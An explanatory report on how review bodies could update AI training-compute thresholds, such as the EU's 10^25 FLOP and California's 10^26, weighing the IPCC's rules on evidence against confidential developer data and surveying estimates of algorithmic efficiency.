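# Published literature and confidential industry data in expert review of AI compute thresholds

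## What is a review of an AI compute threshold, and what evidence does it need?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties, or a prohibition, apply to the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion steps.

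FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of steps that hardware performs per second. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulatory proposals use both FLOP and FLOPS, for example 10^20 FLOPS for the capacity of a cluster of chips and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster working at 10^20 FLOPS would perform 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

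Compute appeals to lawmakers largely for practical reasons. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that outsiders can detect large training runs because they need physical sites that draw a lot of power, that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that computing operations can be counted. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that a limit on compute takes effect before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests for dangerous abilities can miss failures that nobody thought to test for.

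Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, but the amount of compute needed for a given ability changes as training methods improve. Reviewing a compute threshold means checking whether it still identifies models with the abilities that concern lawmakers, and proposing or setting another if it does not. The group that does this, called the review body, may be a government department or a panel of outside experts.

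### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of compute. Researchers state its gain as a factor, g: the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If a certain capability needs an amount C of training compute today, it will need C/g in a year's time, C/g² in two years and C/g^t in t years. A threshold meant to catch every model with that capability has to fall at the same rate:

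T(t) = T₀ / g^t

Here T₀ is the threshold at the start and T(t) is the threshold t years later. If g were 10, a value chosen for easy arithmetic, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should drop to 10^24 after one year and to 10^22 after three. If legislators leave it at 10^25, a developer after three years can reach the same capability with a thousandth of the compute that would trigger any duty. The formula assumes that g stays constant. If g varies, the reviewer divides by each year's factor in turn. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60 a year.

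A second drift runs in the opposite direction, because developers keep using more compute to train their largest models. Ansari reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled about every year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. If the law is meant to single out the leading models of the day, the threshold has to rise roughly in step with the compute those models use.

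A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient models that have the worrying capability while covering ordinary models that have merely become large. No single number fixes both problems, and a review body cannot tell whether evidence supports lowering or raising its threshold until it has settled what the threshold is for. Current laws lean towards tracking the leading models, while proposals for an international cap target a fixed level of danger.

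### The thresholds in force and who may change them

The EU sets its threshold in Article 51 of its AI Act (*Article 51*, European Commission AI Act Service Desk, text as consolidated on 27 July 2026). A general-purpose AI model (one usable for many different tasks) is classed as a model "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models in this class must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the Act's requirements for all general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also designate a model below the threshold as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

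The Commission appointed that panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel's tasks include advising on how to classify models.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. A delegated act lets the Commission amend non-essential parts of a law without sending the whole law back through Parliament. Ansari observes that the Act contains no formula for the adjustment. The wording of Article 51(3) also leaves the direction open, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper computation is a reason to raise it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers,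 favours raising it, with the aim of continuing to single out the most advanced models, either by moving the number or by adding further thresholds.

In practice, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. The following month, the Commission's research service published an outside study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They propose regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. According to Ansari, they also recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

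Progress since then has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a compute-threshold review among the year's priorities, based on an internal Commission note. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The consolidated text of July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

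California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI policy documents, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Under the statute, anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer", a term that ordinarily means a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

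By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the definitions. Changing the threshold requires a new law. The term "frontier model" is meant to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, which again means following the leading developers. But the Legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

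Several of the criteria the Department must weigh concern evidence directly. The definitions should reflect the scientific literature. A developer should be able to tell before training starts whether the law will cover it, and outside parties should be able to verify whether it does.

This first review has already begun. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited anyone to comment through an online form until 1 June 2026. On the form, the Department warns submitters not to include confidential or proprietary information and reserves the right to publish every response under the submitter's name. A frontier developer could therefore use the form to argue for a particular threshold, but not to share the private measurements that support it. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its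 register of agency reports, gives the January due date and lists no filed report so far.

### Proposals for an international cap that falls

Some researchers want governments to agree on a compute ceiling that no developer anywhere may exceed. The falling formula applies in full to such a ceiling, because the ceiling is meant to keep a fixed level of danger out of reach even as reaching it takes less compute.

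Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such a ceiling, called the "Compute Pause Button", enforced through limits built into chips, hardware tracking, and export controls. They accept that better training methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, so they propose regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limit and giving regulators the power to act on the revision quickly. They point to the Commission's delegated acts as a way to do this.

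They also suggest how the panel might choose the new number. The panel would maintain a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They want a substantial safety margin too, because such tests are still imprecise. The procedure is sensible, but it depends on the panel knowing how much compute the new model took, a figure the developer holds.

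Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a stricter regime that builds on a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. States would ban training above a threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. If it nonetheless becomes possible to train dangerous models below the threshold, the threshold must come down. In his discussion of algorithmic progress, Barnett does not specify who would lower it.

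He adds that as the compute required shrinks, small clusters that nobody monitors become sufficient, so an estimate of g also affects how small a cluster inspectors have to worry about. At the extreme, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough, and control through compute would probably become infeasible. The research restrictions are meant to delay that point, but they would probably also reduce the open literature that outsiders use to estimate g.

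The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, argues in GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* for a shared reference band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, combined with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Its proposal is conditional on governments reviewing the band as algorithms improve.

### What a reviewer has to know

In any legal setting, a review depends on a few facts. One is how much compute developers used in their recent training runs. A threshold that follows the leading models depends almost entirely on this. Developers know it best because they plan and run the training. Ansari finds that all the regimes he surveys rely on figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check those figures or to establish that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

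A review also needs an estimate of the yearly rate of efficiency gain, g. In principle anyone can estimate it from two models that do equally well on the same test. If one model needed C₁ of training compute and another, released n years later, needed C₂, then g = (C₁/C₂)^(1/n). A fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP over two years gives a factor of about 3.2 a year. Any error in the compute figures carries over into g. A developer can get a better estimate by training small models with the old and new methods, holding everything else equal, and comparing the results. It can do this months before it publishes anything, if it publishes at all.

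To review a threshold meant to cap danger, a reviewer most needs to know the least compute that now reaches the capability of concern. The reviewer can project this figure from an older one with the formula above, or look for it directly by finding the model trained with the least compute that passes an agreed test. The direct search is a useful check on the projection, but public evidence gives only an upper limit, because someone may have reached the capability with less compute without publishing it. Developers know about their own unpublished experiments but not their rivals', so no single company can be sure of the minimum across the industry. Governments and the public, not developers, are the natural judges of which capability ought to cause concern, and outside testers can measure released models.

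A review body that wants current answers is thus pushed to seek data from the companies it may end up regulating. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School, examines the same difficulty for assessments of AI risk in general. One model it considers is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports rely on peer-reviewed literature and typically take five to seven years. Another is the international report on advanced AI that the British government commissioned in 2023. That report drew on some work that had not passed peer review, because the field moves too fast to wait for journals, but it used only published sources and had no mechanism for taking in proprietary data.

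Pouget and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could influence what data companies choose to share, and that reviewers would have to vet this data rigorously where they cannot rely on peer review. They doubt that any single process can meet every demand at once. In their view, an assessment has to rely on peer-reviewed work to be rigorous, but doing so "rules out the most current proprietary information" that the leading AI companies hold.

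## What sources do the IPCC's rules allow?

Despite the IPCC's reputation for peer review, its rules let authors cite company reports, government documents and even unpublished papers, provided that reviewers can see them. For data held by AI developers, this access requirement is a bigger obstacle than peer review.

The IPCC is a United Nations body, founded in 1988, with 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. Volunteer authors in three working groups assess what others have written about climate change. The first group covers the physical science, the second impacts and adaptation, and the third ways of cutting emissions. Appendix A to the IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) sets out how authors prepare a report, and Annex 2 to that appendix covers how they may use literature.

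### What Annex 2 requires

Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed scientific, technical and socio-economic literature where it exists. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations. Reports that have not passed journal peer review are called grey literature. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Annex 2 rules out blogs, social networking sites, broadcast media and personal communications of scientific results, such as a finding that a scientist e-mails to an author.

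The team writing a chapter must review the quality and validity of every source before using it. Annex 2 contains no test for this, but a footnote refers authors to guidance in the IPCC's *Notes on the Informal Task Group on Procedures* (2010). The guidance is a list of questions about who produced the document and what their qualifications are, whether anyone reviewed it and how credible the reviewers were, whether other evidence supports it, who paid for the research, whether the publisher might have an agenda, and why the work did not appear in a journal. Two careful teams could answer these questions differently about the same company report.

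An author who uses a source that is "not publicly or commercially available" must send the full reference and a copy to the Technical Support Unit, the staff who serve the working group. (A journal article behind a paywall does not count as such a source, since anyone can buy it.) During the review period, the working group's co-chairs must give the document to any reviewer who asks for it. The IPCC's Secretariat stores it after publication, in case somebody alleges an error. The main text of Appendix A also requires authors to fully justify including such material.

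### The glacier error and the 2010 review

Edwards (2022), in *Peer Review*, recalls that the IPCC's first chairman, Bert Bolin, attached great importance to basing its first report, of 1990, only on peer-reviewed publications. Later rules also allowed other material, largely to include information about companies. The version of Annex 2 in force in 2010 explained that information about private firms' experience in cutting emissions or adapting to climate change often appeared only in industry journals, working papers or internal documents.

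This went wrong in the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007. Its volume on impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The volume cited a report by WWF, a conservation group, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article based on remarks by one glaciologist. Reviewers queried the passage in draft, but the date stayed in. In January 2010 the IPCC conceded that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that its standards of evidence had not been properly applied.

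Critics could trace the date back to the magazine because the WWF report was public, although public access did not prevent the mistake. If the IPCC authors had cited a document that only they could read, outsiders would have had an implausible date and no way to find its source.

The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, for an independent review. According to Edwards, the Council found the review process essentially sound, but it worried that authors under time pressure might not give every comment enough attention. Reviewers had sent more than 90,000 comments on the Fourth Assessment. The Council also asked for clearer guidance on judging grey literature, a list of the kinds that are unacceptable, and labels in the reports for unpublished and non-peer-reviewed material.

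The Council also quoted Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk's count of the references in the 2001 Third Assessment Report. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references in the volume on physical science, 59 per cent in the volume on impacts and 36 per cent in the volume on cutting emissions. The journal share may have risen since then. The volume on cutting emissions, like a review of a compute threshold, needs facts about what companies build and how efficiently it runs, so a threshold review under IPCC rules would probably rely heavily on grey literature too.

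The IPCC revised Annex 2 in 2011. The annex now lists unacceptable kinds of source, as the Council had asked, but it does not require labels. It no longer even requires a note in the reference list that a source is unpublished. Authors also no longer have to name one or two people who can answer questions about the source, or say whether the public can get the underlying data.

The same reforms produced a procedure for correcting errors, now Annex 3. Anyone may report an alleged error to the Secretariat. The working group's leaders decide whether to act. If the chapter's authors deny the error, the dispute can go to a committee of at least three experts who did not help draft the chapter. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, and nobody may use it to bring in newer findings.

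This is a serious limitation for a compute threshold, because a correct estimate soon goes out of date. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for two workshops, puts the time needed to produce a report at three to four years. The lowest estimate Barnett cites is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold in three years.

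### Have the rules changed since 2013?

The IPCC last amended Appendix A, which contains its rules on sources, in October 2013, and that amendment changed only deadlines in the error procedure. This is according to a list of every amendment to the IPCC's principles and procedures, in a paper for its March 2026 session (IPCC, 2026). The list also labels a 2015 entry "Appendix A", but this appears to be a mistake, because the entry concerns the size of the IPCC's elected leadership, the Bureau, which other entries place in Appendix C. Appendix A is still in use. A notice on the British government's website, *IPCC Special Report on Climate Change and Cities Second Order Draft*, includes it among the documents for experts who want to review that draft.

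The rules may be revised, since the principles require a review every five years and the latest was due in 2025. Much of the discussion about sources so far concerns knowledge that is not published in journals. The background material for the February 2026 workshops, which the IPCC has not endorsed, describes reliance on peer-reviewed literature as a barrier to Indigenous knowledge, which people often pass on orally or record only in grey literature. It also notes that the IPCC has no standard method for assessing the quality of sources that have not been peer-reviewed, and no definition of "practitioner knowledge", roughly the know-how of professionals who put plans into effect. An AI developer's engineers have similar know-how, and a threshold review would have the same trouble deciding how to weigh it.

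The workshop material describes a more permissive approach at IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity. IPBES accepts songs and videos as evidence, and it has rules on obtaining informed consent from Indigenous people who contribute knowledge in its workshops. Bodies like the IPCC are therefore already familiar with the idea that those who hold knowledge may set terms for its use, though these terms protect communities' rights over their knowledge, not commercial secrets.

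In their submissions to the March session, collated by the IPCC (2026), governments disagreed about whether to change the rules on literature. Russia wanted peer-reviewed literature to keep its priority, while India, Panama and Saudi Arabia asked for easier inclusion of literature from developing countries, including credible work without peer review. Germany thought better guidance would be enough, without changing the rules. In their points on literature, none of the governments proposed admitting evidence that reviewers could not see. According to the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026), governments noted the diversity of views and left the matter to future sessions.

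### Who reviews a draft, and what governments approve

A report goes through two rounds of outside comment. The first full draft goes to experts, normally for eight weeks. A revised draft then goes to experts and governments together, for at least eight weeks, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Authors must reply to every comment and give a reason if they reject it. Each chapter has review editors, usually senior scientists, who make sure the authors consider substantive comments properly. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies.

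Edwards counts 199,630 comments on the three main volumes of the Sixth Assessment. He notes that reviewers have less power than a journal's referees because they can recommend changes but not rejection.

Governments formally endorse different parts of the report in different ways. They approve the Summary for Policymakers, which is around 30 pages long, line by line after a further round of written comments. Approval means that the summary is consistent with the facts in the full report, and the lead authors advise delegates on this. Delegates may press for wording that suits their countries, though Edwards thinks the need for consensus generally limits how much any one of them can achieve.

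Governments only accept the chapters, which run to thousands of pages. Acceptance means they agree that the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, but they have not discussed it line by line. The cover must state that they have "not approved in detail" what is inside. The lead authors remain responsible for the content. After acceptance, authors may make only minor editorial changes and changes needed to make a chapter consistent with the approved summary. Governments adopt the long version of the Synthesis Report, which combines the working groups' findings. Adoption is an intermediate procedure in which they go through the text section by section.

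Delegates therefore do not vote on individual sources, but they can trace any sentence they doubt in the summary to a chapter, and from there to a document that reviewers were free to read. They could not do this for a sentence based on confidential data unless the IPCC changed its procedure.

### Why a reviewer's promise would not protect a trade secret

The IPCC accepts unpublished sources, by which it means documents that the public cannot obtain but any reviewer can have on request. Confidential data differ because their owner lets only named people see them, under conditions. The IPCC has no category for evidence that reviewers may not see, and Annex 2 makes no exception for commercial secrets.

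The IPCC's *Expert Review of the Working Group III contribution* required reviewers for the Sixth Assessment to agree not to cite, quote or distribute the drafts or any unpublished literature they received. It also asked them not to discuss the drafts on blogs or in other media. These terms suit drafts, which need protection only until governments accept the final version, but a trade secret needs protection for as long as it has commercial value.

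Almost anyone with some expertise can make this promise. People who register give their contact details, describe their expertise, list up to five publications and state their highest degree. The IPCC accepts them unless they show no relevant qualification, so an engineer from a rival AI company could easily register. The engineer could also do damage without breaking the promise. If a developer's records showed that a certain method halves the compute needed, the engineer could use that method at work without quoting or distributing anything.

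The terms include no penalty for a breach. With thousands of reviewers, a developer would struggle to find out who had leaked a document. The developer could also lose legal protection, because American and EU law protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A court might well doubt that a developer had taken such steps if it gave the secret to any expert who registered and asked.

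*Implementing FAIR data principles in the IPCC seventh assessment cycle*, by Stockhause, Huard and colleagues, describes a case that comes closer to restricted data. The working group on cutting emissions needed data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose licence did not allow the IPCC to put them in its public archive. A memorandum of understanding gave IPCC authors and reviewers, but not the public, access to the raw data, and allowed the IPCC to share the derived numbers behind its figures and tables. A developer's records would be a harder case because the developer would be protecting secrets, whereas the IEA was protecting its income from selling much of its detailed data.

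Annex 2, however, entitles reviewers to the document that an author cites, but not to the data behind it. A journal article is admissible even if its authors never released their data, and Edwards notes that journal referees rarely try to replicate any part of a study. Stockhause and colleagues acknowledge that the data underlying earlier IPCC reports received less scrutiny than the text. Even in the Sixth Assessment, the working group on physical science released final data and code for only about a third of the figures in its main report. An AI developer could publish an article about its gains in algorithmic efficiency, keep the training records confidential, and still satisfy the rules on sources.

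### Four kinds of evidence about AI

Suppose a panel reviewing a compute threshold adopted Appendix A as it stands, and a university group had posted a preprint (a paper put online before peer review) with a new estimate of efficiency gains. The 2010 guidance let report authors cite such a paper in the first two drafts if the researchers had submitted it for peer review and the Technical Support Unit had a copy. If no journal had accepted the paper by the final draft, the report authors had to remove it and any statement that relied on it alone.

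Annex 2 is less clear about preprints that are never submitted to a journal. Such a preprint might count as a report from a research institution if the chapter team vouched for its quality. A panel on AI would need a clear rule, since many influential AI papers are never submitted to a journal.

A developer's public technical report is admissible as an industry report. The questions in the 2010 guidance would still give the chapter team reasons for caution, since the company paid for the work, may have written the report partly to promote a product, and may have had only its own staff check it. The team could reasonably quote a training-compute figure from the report as the company's claim, with a caveat. Annex 2 appears to bar the team from citing the same figure from a company blog post, even though the post is just as public and comes from the same people. If the report left the figure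 out, nothing in Appendix A would oblige the developer to supply it.

If a researcher at the company briefed the authors orally, the authors could not cite the briefing, because it would be a personal communication. The researcher could write the result down and let the authors pass on copies, which would make it an unpublished source. The researcher could also present it at an IPCC expert meeting. Authors may use the published proceedings of these meetings, although the proceedings do not go through the IPCC's formal review. Or the researcher could register as a reviewer and comment on the draft, but according to Edwards, authors commonly reject comments that published, peer-reviewed literature does not support. An uncited briefing could still influence which published papers the authors chose to trust, and outside reviewers would have no way of knowing.

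The last case is a confidential training log, which records the chips a developer used, how long it used them, the settings and the results. It may well be the best evidence of the four on how much compute a model took. Annex 2 does not exclude it for coming from industry or for lacking peer review, and a chapter team might find it sound. The problem is the developer's condition that only three named people may read it, which prevents the co-chairs from giving it to a reviewer who asks. If the developer drops that condition, the log becomes an ordinary unpublished source. If it instead publishes a short report giving only the total compute, the panel can cite the report, but reviewers cannot check the total against the log.

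## How much can published sources show about training compute and algorithmic efficiency?

When a developer publishes only the total compute of a training run, outsiders can still check whether it is plausible by estimating it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Neither method requires the training log, but both require facts that the developer may have kept private.

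### Estimating a training run from outside

To calculate compute from model and data size, researchers commonly use the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, rely on it, for example. The 6 comes from counting steps. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. An invented model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

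The approximation suits a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N has to be the number used per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. Using 30 billion for N would overstate the compute tenfold.

The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the training time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest when they wait for data or for each other.

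Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run takes

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

An outsider might know the number and type of chips but have to guess how long the training run lasted and how fully it used them. If the run could have lasted 60 to 120 days at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, the estimate ranges from about 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The whole range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the outsider can be confident that the model exceeds it. But the top of the range just reaches California's threshold of 10^26, so the outsider cannot tell whether the model is a "frontier model" there. Rough estimates are good enough for models far from a threshold, but not for models close to one, which are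 the ones that will be disputed.

Outsiders who can use both methods can compare the results, and a large gap suggests that one of their assumptions is wrong. But both methods can miss part of the total. The token count a developer publishes usually covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. California's definition also counts post-training, which includes later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. News of a new data centre shows how many chips a developer has, but not how many it used for a particular model.

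### What developers still publish

Some developers publish nearly everything these calculations need. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. He chose these models partly because their developers had described the training in detail. Some of the papers that introduced the improvements still gave too little information to calculate the compute. He obtained some figures by writing to the papers' authors, but a panel working under the IPCC's Annex 2 could not have cited such letters. He also notes that companies may not want to reveal how much hardware they have, and that papers leave out failed experiments.

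Much less is public about closed models, whose developers offer access without releasing the parameters. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, keeps a public database of training-compute estimates for open and closed models. It labels the estimates by how much it trusts them, using terms such as "Confident" or "Likely". But its newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that a model's training compute is often unknown. For post-training, there is too little public data to estimate a trend.

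These gaps affected the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with test scores. The main analysis left out models whose compute estimates were rated less certain than "Likely", and it had no usable estimate for OpenAI's o1, an important early reasoning model. Early versions suggested that efficiency improved about 200-fold a year. The author then found wrong compute figures in the database for a couple of small models, including Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. After corrections, the central results were 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

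That episode shows how fragile such estimates are, but also why publishing the data helps. The author could find the errors because anyone can inspect the database. Ho and colleagues also published the code and data for their 2024 study, and another researcher, Parker Whitfill, later found a bug in the code that made little difference. A review body that relied on confidential figures would have to find such mistakes itself.

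Reviewers can also use published trends to estimate the compute of the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* plots the training compute of leading models from 2012 to 2025 and estimates that it grew about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive ones. Reviewers can extend this trend to estimate roughly how large the biggest runs of 2026 are, but they cannot use it to tell which models have crossed a threshold.

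Developers sometimes publish efficiency figures without evidence. Epoch AI points to an estimate in Anthropic's safety policy that post-training improves efficiency threefold a year. Anthropic calls the estimate informal and does not explain it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as guessing in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. These figures may well rest on good internal records, but outsiders cannot check the figures.

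### How the main studies measure efficiency

Researchers usually cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they typically estimate it as the rise in capability that growth in training compute does not account for. Economists similarly credit technology with the economic growth that added labour and capital do not explain.

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues is the standard historical estimate. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. The scores measure how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. The authors started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its size and training data:

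L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model, and the other constants determine how quickly the error shrinks as N and D grow. The authors then replaced N and D with "effective" values that rise over time:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year in which a model came out and Y₀ is a reference year. A newer model therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. The constants a and b have the values that best fit the 231 models. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

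"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This corresponds to a yearly factor g of about 2.7, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI reports that the interval is much wider with updated data, from 1.5 to 64.

The equations assume that all developers are equally good at any given date, which is untrue. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that differences between developers' methods can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. If developers with better methods also tend to use more compute, or less, the equations attribute some of the effect of one to the other. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic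 Progress* (2025) calculates that the 2024 study overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. If that is right, the compute needed falls by only about a tenth each year, not nearly two-thirds. This is a rough calculation rather than a new estimate, but it means that even threefold a year is not a safe lower limit.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from method more cleanly. They wanted to compare models over many years, but any one benchmark (a standard test) soon becomes too easy, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Where two benchmarks had some models in common, the authors could infer how much harder one was than the other, and so compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

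They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F and the quality of its method, b:

capability = k × log(F) + b

Estimating k, which measures how much extra compute helps, required models that differed in compute but shared the same method and data. Three Meta model families had enough data, with four models each: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Across them, k averaged 0.168. For the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year.

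The result depends heavily on those 12 models. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The authors could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of the study's five authors, but this step relies on another company's published models.

MIRI used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. It took a level of capability, found the first model to reach it, and looked for later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. A line through these models shows how fast the compute needed is falling. The author repeated this for a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median result was a 16-fold fall each year. An average that gave more weight to the levels the author trusted most was about 60-fold. Taking other studies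 into account, the author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Each line is based on only a few models. In the main results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the yearly fall is about twofold at one score and about 30,000-fold at another. One commenter objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which he thought had used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. The commenter conceded that his claim was wrong but still distrusted the average.

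The author also made a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the author predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The commenter predicted about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall, so they disagreed less than their argument suggested. Testing these predictions now would require scores on the 2025 version of the index and reliable compute figures for the models likely to qualify.

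In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked which improvements could have produced the roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 reported in the 2024 study. They ran ablation experiments, removing an improvement from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. At small scale, the improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. The researchers estimate that other improvements, such as better data, would bring the total reduction to less than a hundredfold.

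Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that save more compute in larger models. One is the move from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other is a better division of compute between larger models and more data. When the authors extended their results to the size of models typical in 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes made up 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, however, because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the projection extends to 10^23.

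None of the four studies includes a model released in 2026. They are not fully independent either, since MIRI took its compute figures from Epoch AI, whose staff also worked on both studies led by Ho.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once someone has reached it. Progress at the frontier is how much improved methods help the leading developers reach new capabilities. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how well older methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them.

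Catch-up is probably faster. Followers know that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the leader did it. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold comes from leaving out the compute used to train the teacher.

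Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because they wanted to measure only the compute of the final training run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* includes them, on the grounds that later developers will use existing models by default. Including them makes more sense for a threshold meant to cap danger, because learning from another model doesn't make a model safer. Outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled, so neither study can apply its rule with much confidence.

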